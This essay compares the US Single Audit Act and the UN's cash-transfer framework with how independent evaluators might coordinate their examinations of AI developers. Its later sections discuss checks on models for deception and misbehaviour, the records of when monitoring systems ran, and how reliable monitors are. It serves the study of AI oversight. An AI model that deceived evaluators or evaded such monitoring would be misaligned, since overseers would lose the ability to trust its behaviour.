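Aid donors kept separate systems partly because each had to account for its own money. They could avoid some repeated checks if a single check of the recipient satisfied them all. The United States has required such a check by law since the 1980s, and its scheme now produces tens of thousands of audits a year. Four UN agencies adopted a similar scheme in 2005, but six years later only two countries were applying it jointly.

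### The Single Audit Act

An American city may get federal money for housing, buses and schools from different programmes. Before 1984, federal agencies could demand a separate audit for each programme, according to the encyclopedia article *Single Audit Act of 1984 with Amendments*. In the full title of *Grant Auditing* (1979), GAO, Congress's audit office, called this "A Maze of Inconsistency, Gaps, and Duplication". A lack of coordination had apparently caused both the gaps and the duplication. GAO's ideal was one audit that every funder would accept.

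Agencies tried single audits before any law required them, with little success. In March 1984, GAO's *Financial Management* (1984) reported to Congress that major problems remained and that the single audit's objectives needed to be clearly defined. Congress defined them that October in the *Single Audit Act of 1984*.

A state or local government that received at least $100,000 in federal aid in a year had to have a single audit. One that received between $25,000 and $100,000 could choose the separate programme audits instead, and one that received less was exempt from both. An independent auditor checks whether the accounts are fair, whether the recipient has adequate controls over federal money, and whether it has obeyed the rules of each major programme. For a government spending $50 million of federal money, any programme above $1.5 million was major.

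This audit replaces the financial audits that individual programmes would otherwise require. Federal agencies must rely on it to the extent that it gives them the information they need. They may order more audits but must arrange the funding. The Act does not require the single audit to examine whether a programme is efficient or achieves its purpose. An education official can therefore use it to check whether a school district spent its reading grant lawfully, but would need other evidence to find out whether the children learned to read.

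The White House budget office assigns "cognizant agencies" to make sure that a recipient's audit happens on time and reaches the right officials, and to coordinate any extra audits so that they build on the first.

Congress extended the law to all types of recipient in 1996. The threshold has since risen to $1 million, according to the website PolicyRisk. GAO's *Single Audits* counts about 40,000 audits for the 2023 financial year, when federal awards totaled $1.1 trillion.

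### Can funders trust the shared audit?

GAO's *Single Audit* (1994) reports that state and local officials said the process had improved their financial management, for example by prompting them to install new accounting systems. This is encouraging, but interviews can't show what would have happened without the Act. Figures on how much money the Act saved are hard to find. A single audit costs significantly more than a basic audit of financial statements, so it is poor value for a recipient with one small grant. GAO recommended raising the lowest audit threshold from $25,000 to $100,000 to spare such recipients the expense.

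The best evidence on quality comes from the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency's *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* (2007). The council, a group of federal inspectors general, had reviewers examine 208 audits drawn at random from more than 38,000. From these it estimated the quality of all the audits:

| Federal money the recipient spent | Acceptable | Limited reliability | Unacceptable |
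|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million or more | 63.5% | 12.5% | 24.0% |
| $500,000 to $50 million | 48.2% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| All recipients | 48.6% | 16.0% | 35.5% |

The acceptable audits covered 92.9% of the federal money in the sample, because a few very large recipients accounted for most of it. But even among large recipients, almost a quarter of audits were unacceptable. Many of the faults were missing test records, which don't prove that the auditor skipped the tests. More seriously, in 16 of the 208 audits the auditor wrongly reported having audited at least one programme as a major one, so funders could have relied on an opinion that had no proper basis.

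Grant recipients hire their own auditors, as AI developers do. The headline results can't show how much of the poor audit work is due to this arrangement, and the council blamed a lack of professional care.

Funders who share an audit also share its mistakes. Suppose five funders each commission an audit of the same accounts, and each audit has a 35.5% chance of being unacceptable. If the auditors fail independently, the chance that all five are unacceptable is 0.355⁵, or about 0.6%. If the funders share one audit, the chance that they have no acceptable audit is 35.5%. The shared audit costs much less, so the funders could spend part of the saving on checking the auditor's work, as the inspectors general did.

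Even a good audit may not lead to any changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Searching the Federal Audit Clearinghouse* describes a GAO finding that some agencies awarded new grants without making sure the recipients had fixed earlier problems. In some cases, auditors had reported the same serious weakness for more than a decade.

### The UN's Harmonized Approach to Cash Transfers

UN agencies often work by giving cash to a local partner, such as a health ministry or a charity. In 2005 the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), the children's agency UNICEF and the World Food Programme adopted the Harmonized Approach to Cash Transfers (HACT), so that partners would no longer face different financial rules from each. It has four steps:

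1. A "macro assessment" examines the country's public finances, including whether its national audit office could audit the partners.
2. A "micro assessment" rates the financial risk of each partner that expects more than about $100,000 a year from all the agencies combined. Agencies that share a partner assess it together.
3. Each agency uses the rating to decide how to pay, for example in advance or by reimbursement, and how closely to check.
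4. The agencies carry out spot checks, site visits and audits, under a joint plan where possible.

Partners also use one common form to request cash and report how they spent it.

*Joint Audit of the Governance Arrangements for the Harmonized Approach* (2012), by the internal auditors of UNDP and UNFPA, examined the scheme's first six years and rated its governance "unsatisfactory". UN country teams had planned to comply in 103 countries by January 2009. By late 2011, UNDP, UNFPA and UNICEF were applying HACT in common in two countries, Bhutan and Tanzania. The agencies also disagreed about how many countries complied, with UNICEF counting 60 and UNFPA nine.

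Country teams used the simplest parts of the scheme most. About 85% of countries used the common form consistently, 69% had completed the macro assessment and 47% the micro assessments, but only 32% had joint plans for checks and audits. These figures are self-reported and may be too high, but they suggest that agencies find it much easier to use the same form than to plan checks and audits together.

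The auditors found no evidence that HACT had saved money. One reason is that in 36 countries with good data, the agencies shared only 13% of their 2,648 partners. If each shared partner worked with exactly two agencies, assessing it once instead of twice would cut total assessments by less than 12%. HACT also required new assessments and spot checks, which could easily cost more than the joint assessments saved. The UN's coordination office fairly objected that the low number of shared partners was not a failure of the scheme, but that low number still limits how much joint assessments can save.

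Nobody was clearly in charge of HACT. Some officials thought the UN's resident coordinator in each country was responsible, while others pointed out that coordinators had no power to make agencies comply. When the auditors addressed their recommendations to the HACT advisory committee, it replied that the recommendations should go to the individual agencies. The UN team in Vietnam had raised the threshold for a micro assessment to $500,000, which halved the number of assessments UNFPA's partners would have needed.

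The UN then hired the accounting firm KPMG to suggest changes. In *Proposed Revisions to the Harmonized Approach to Cash Transfers (HACT) Framework* (2013), KPMG defended the basic idea but explained that "harmonized" should mean using the same tools, not necessarily working jointly. Each agency would stay accountable for its own cash, and one would lead the checks on a shared partner. KPMG warned that HACT might cost more than the old system in the short term. The UN revised the framework in 2014, so the 2012 audit is weak evidence about how the scheme works now. The framework is still in use; UNICEF's internal auditors examined it in their 2025 audit of the Eswatini office.

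Legal authority probably explains much of the difference between the two schemes. Congress could order every federal agency to rely on the single audit, but no UN body could force the agencies to run HACT together. AI evaluators are more like the UN agencies in this respect, since they have separate boards and no common authority that can order them to cooperate.

### Donors who keep checking

UN organisations are recipients too, and their donors examine them repeatedly. The UN's financial regulations make its Board of Auditors "solely responsible for the conduct of the audit". But *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations* (Miranda Hita, 2025), a study of 28 organisations for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found that many donors still want their own checks. Almost 60% of the organisations said they lacked the capacity to respond adequately.

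A donor that pays for one project wants to know about that project, which the standard audit may barely mention, so it asks for more information. Contributions earmarked for particular purposes grew by 70% between 2013 and 2023 and now make up 60% of the UN system's revenue. Organisations competing for money also accept onerous conditions to get it. Several international initiatives to simplify donors' requests have had little effect.

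The case against these requests relies largely on statements from organisations that would like fewer of them. Miranda Hita interviewed some donors, but only seven of 24 governments answered his questionnaire. Some organisations also told him that donors' demands had helped by setting clear minimum standards for newer risks, such as data privacy. Even a burdensome additional examiner can notice something that the standard audit leaves out.

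### Two different parallels

When many evaluators work with one AI developer, they ask for similar documents and want to see the same few specialists, as donor missions do when many of them visit one country. The comparison covers only the visits, because evaluators do not bring the developer money.

The parallel with ordinary donor coordination is close when one evaluator has many funders. If five foundations support Transluce, each may want its own application, accounts and annual report. One independent check of Transluce's finances, security and conflicts of interest could satisfy all five. An American nonprofit evaluator that spent more than $1 million of federal money in a year would already need a single audit.

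Confusing the two cases can lead to the wrong conclusion. Five funders can accept one set of accounts and lose very little, because each would have received much the same information anyway, but five evaluators who accept one test of a model lose four chances to discover that the test was wrong. Conversely, a pooled fund could spare Transluce a great deal of paperwork without saving OpenAI's engineers any meetings.

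The same governments both fund and examine UN organisations. This makes the organisations a useful comparison, but it also means that evidence about their paperwork doesn't always apply to an AI developer.

### Comparing the two relationships

| Feature | Donors and a recipient | Evaluators and a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Donors can withhold money | The developer can withhold access |
| Payment | Donors fund the recipient and often their own extra checks | The developer pays some evaluators, while others use their own funds |
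| What is scarce | Trained officials | Access, qualified evaluators and a few of the developer's specialists |
| Secrecy | US single audits are public | Much of the evidence is confidential |
| Change | A past year's accounts stay the same | A model can change within weeks |
| Second opinion | Mainly guards against poor auditing | Often valuable in itself, because methods are unsettled |

One of the main worries about coordination is that donors acting together can force a bad policy on a poor country. Evaluators have less power over a company that can choose among them, so acting together may only bring them closer to equal terms with it. For example, SecureBio had four days to test GPT-6 Astra. If it had refused, OpenAI could have asked another evaluator or released the model without the test. A refusal by every respected evaluator would have left OpenAI having to explain why no outsider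 had examined the model's biological risks. However, a joint refusal might raise competition-law problems, and a less scrupulous evaluator could still accept the job.

AI evaluators, unlike donors, also shouldn't have to pay for the extra work their requests create. Miranda Hita wants donors to cover the full cost of their extra requests, which is sensible because a UN agency may otherwise have to take the money from its programmes. But if METR had to pay for the time of OpenAI's engineers, it could afford fewer investigations, and the saving would hardly matter to OpenAI.

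The closest similarity between a ministry and a developer is that much of the burden of visits falls on a few specialists. But the developer can afford to train more of them, so a complaint about too many visitors deserves more sympathy when it comes from a poor country's ministry.

Secrecy makes it harder for one evaluator to rely on another. The 1984 Act requires recipients to make the audit report available to the public within 30 days of its completion, so any funder can read it and notice a weak argument. If Apollo can't see the transcripts behind Transluce's conclusion, it has to trust Transluce's judgement or run its own test.

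A shared finding is also less useful if it soon goes out of date. Suppose a finding about a city's accounting controls has an even chance of still being true after four years, and one about a model's monitoring system has an even chance after four months. If each finding's risk of going out of date is constant over time, the chance that it still holds after a year is about 84% for the city and 12.5% for the model. An annual audit that all funders accept would suit the city well, but the developer would need a new check whenever it changed the system substantially.

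The poor quality of single audits shows that second opinions are useful in grant auditing, and they are useful in AI evaluation too. Accountants have agreed standards, so a reviewer can usually tell whether an auditor did the job properly. AI evaluators lack such standards. Two competent evaluators can follow their own methods correctly and still disagree about whether a model is deceptive, so a second opinion is useful even when neither has made a mistake.

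### Which remedies carry over

Under the Paris Declaration, the recipient country sets the strategy and donors support it. This makes sense when the aim is to help a government carry out its own plans, for which it answers to its citizens. At an AI developer, the same principle would let the company coordinate the evaluators and auditors examining it and decide what they look at. The developer could sensibly keep a shared calendar, provide one contact person and put common documents in one place, but it should not rule out any of their questions.

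The UN's Harmonized Approach to Cash Transfers (HACT) lets agencies use a country's national audit office if the macro assessment finds it capable. Evaluators could similarly rely on a developer's internal audits after testing a sample of them. But national audit offices are normally independent of the ministries they audit, while a developer's internal auditors work for the company. Their findings would be more credible if the auditors reported to a board committee and evaluators could question them in private.

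The cognizant agency is a promising model because it coordinates audits beyond the single audit without taking away other agencies' right to order them. A small outside office could coordinate evaluations and audits in the same way for each AI developer, provided it had more authority than the UN's resident coordinators.

The EU asked its donors to limit how many of them worked in each sector of a country. A similar limit on AI evaluators would be dangerous if it left only one group to study biological weapons. For severe risks, it would be better to require at least two evaluators with different methods, once enough qualified groups exist.

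Pooling works better for the funders of evaluators than for the evaluators' work. But funders who pool their money may all suspend it at once, as many donors did with budget support in Tanzania. An evaluator that gets all its money from one pool should keep a reserve in case the contributors quarrel.

Developers check evaluators' security before sharing secrets with them, much as UN agencies assess their partners. If every developer accepted the same security assessment, evaluators would repeat less of this work, though few would benefit at first. Of the six organisations in OpenAI's and Anthropic's main autumn 2026 engagements, only METR was working with both companies, although SecureBio had also tested a model for OpenAI. The case for evaluators sharing their checks of a developer is stronger, because each of the six was examining a company that at least two others were also examining.

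### Share the facts, not the verdict

Under the Single Audit Act, one auditor establishes basic facts about a grant recipient's money and controls, and each funder can still judge whether its own programme works. Evaluators of an AI developer could separate these two jobs in the same way.

At OpenAI, a shared check could establish which models employees use internally, which version each evaluator tested, when the monitoring system was running, and whether the logs are complete. Apollo, METR and Transluce would then draw their own conclusions about deception or misbehaviour. Suppose four evaluators would each need ten days to establish these facts. If one takes 15 days to do it thoroughly and the other three each spend two days checking a sample, the total falls from 40 days to 21. Without the samples, all four could miss a model left off the shared list.

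Humanitarian organisations are trying something similar. HQAI, which audits aid groups, and OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, are piloting using information from HQAI's audits when OCHA assesses groups that want grants. They also plan to explore using information from OCHA's assessments in HQAI's audits. Some UN agencies go further and accept each other's findings on how well a partner protects people from sexual exploitation. HQAI says its audits could supply all the information UNICEF needs for such an assessment, but it would gain from wider use of its audits, so someone else should check this claim.

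Facts and judgements are not always easy to separate. The dates when a monitor was switched on are facts, and whether it protects the public adequately is a judgement. The claim that it catches 95% of misbehaviour falls in between, because the figure depends on what counts as misbehaviour and which examples the tester chose. Evaluators could share the underlying records and let each group calculate its own figure.

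### Do donors and evaluators want opposite things?

Donors and recipients share a goal, at least officially. Both want the clinic to open, and a donor mission that delays it does harm. Evaluators, by contrast, are there to find out whether a developer's claims are wrong, including claims it would prefer nobody to test, so a lighter burden on the developer may simply mean less scrutiny. On this view, the real problem is that examiners see too little, and the comparison with aid wrongly assumes that there are too many of them.

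This is a strong objection to copying the Paris Declaration, and it rules out putting the developer in charge. It is weaker against the comparison with single audits, because a grant auditor also examines an organisation that may have something to hide. Congress reduced the number of routine audits without giving recipients the right to block further ones.

The donor comparison also holds for fixed costs, because four identical security reviews of one building waste time whether the reviewers have come to help or to investigate. The practical lesson from HACT applies too: organisations adopt common forms more readily than joint work, especially when nobody has the authority to make them cooperate.

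HACT also shows why developers and evaluators should measure their costs before they start to coordinate. KPMG couldn't tell whether the scheme had saved money, partly because the agencies couldn't track the time their staff spent on it. Miranda Hita similarly urges UN organisations to record the cost of donors' extra requests. If OpenAI and its four assessors recorded their staff-days during the first engagements, they could later tell whether a shared set-up had saved time, and how much of the saving came from doing less testing.
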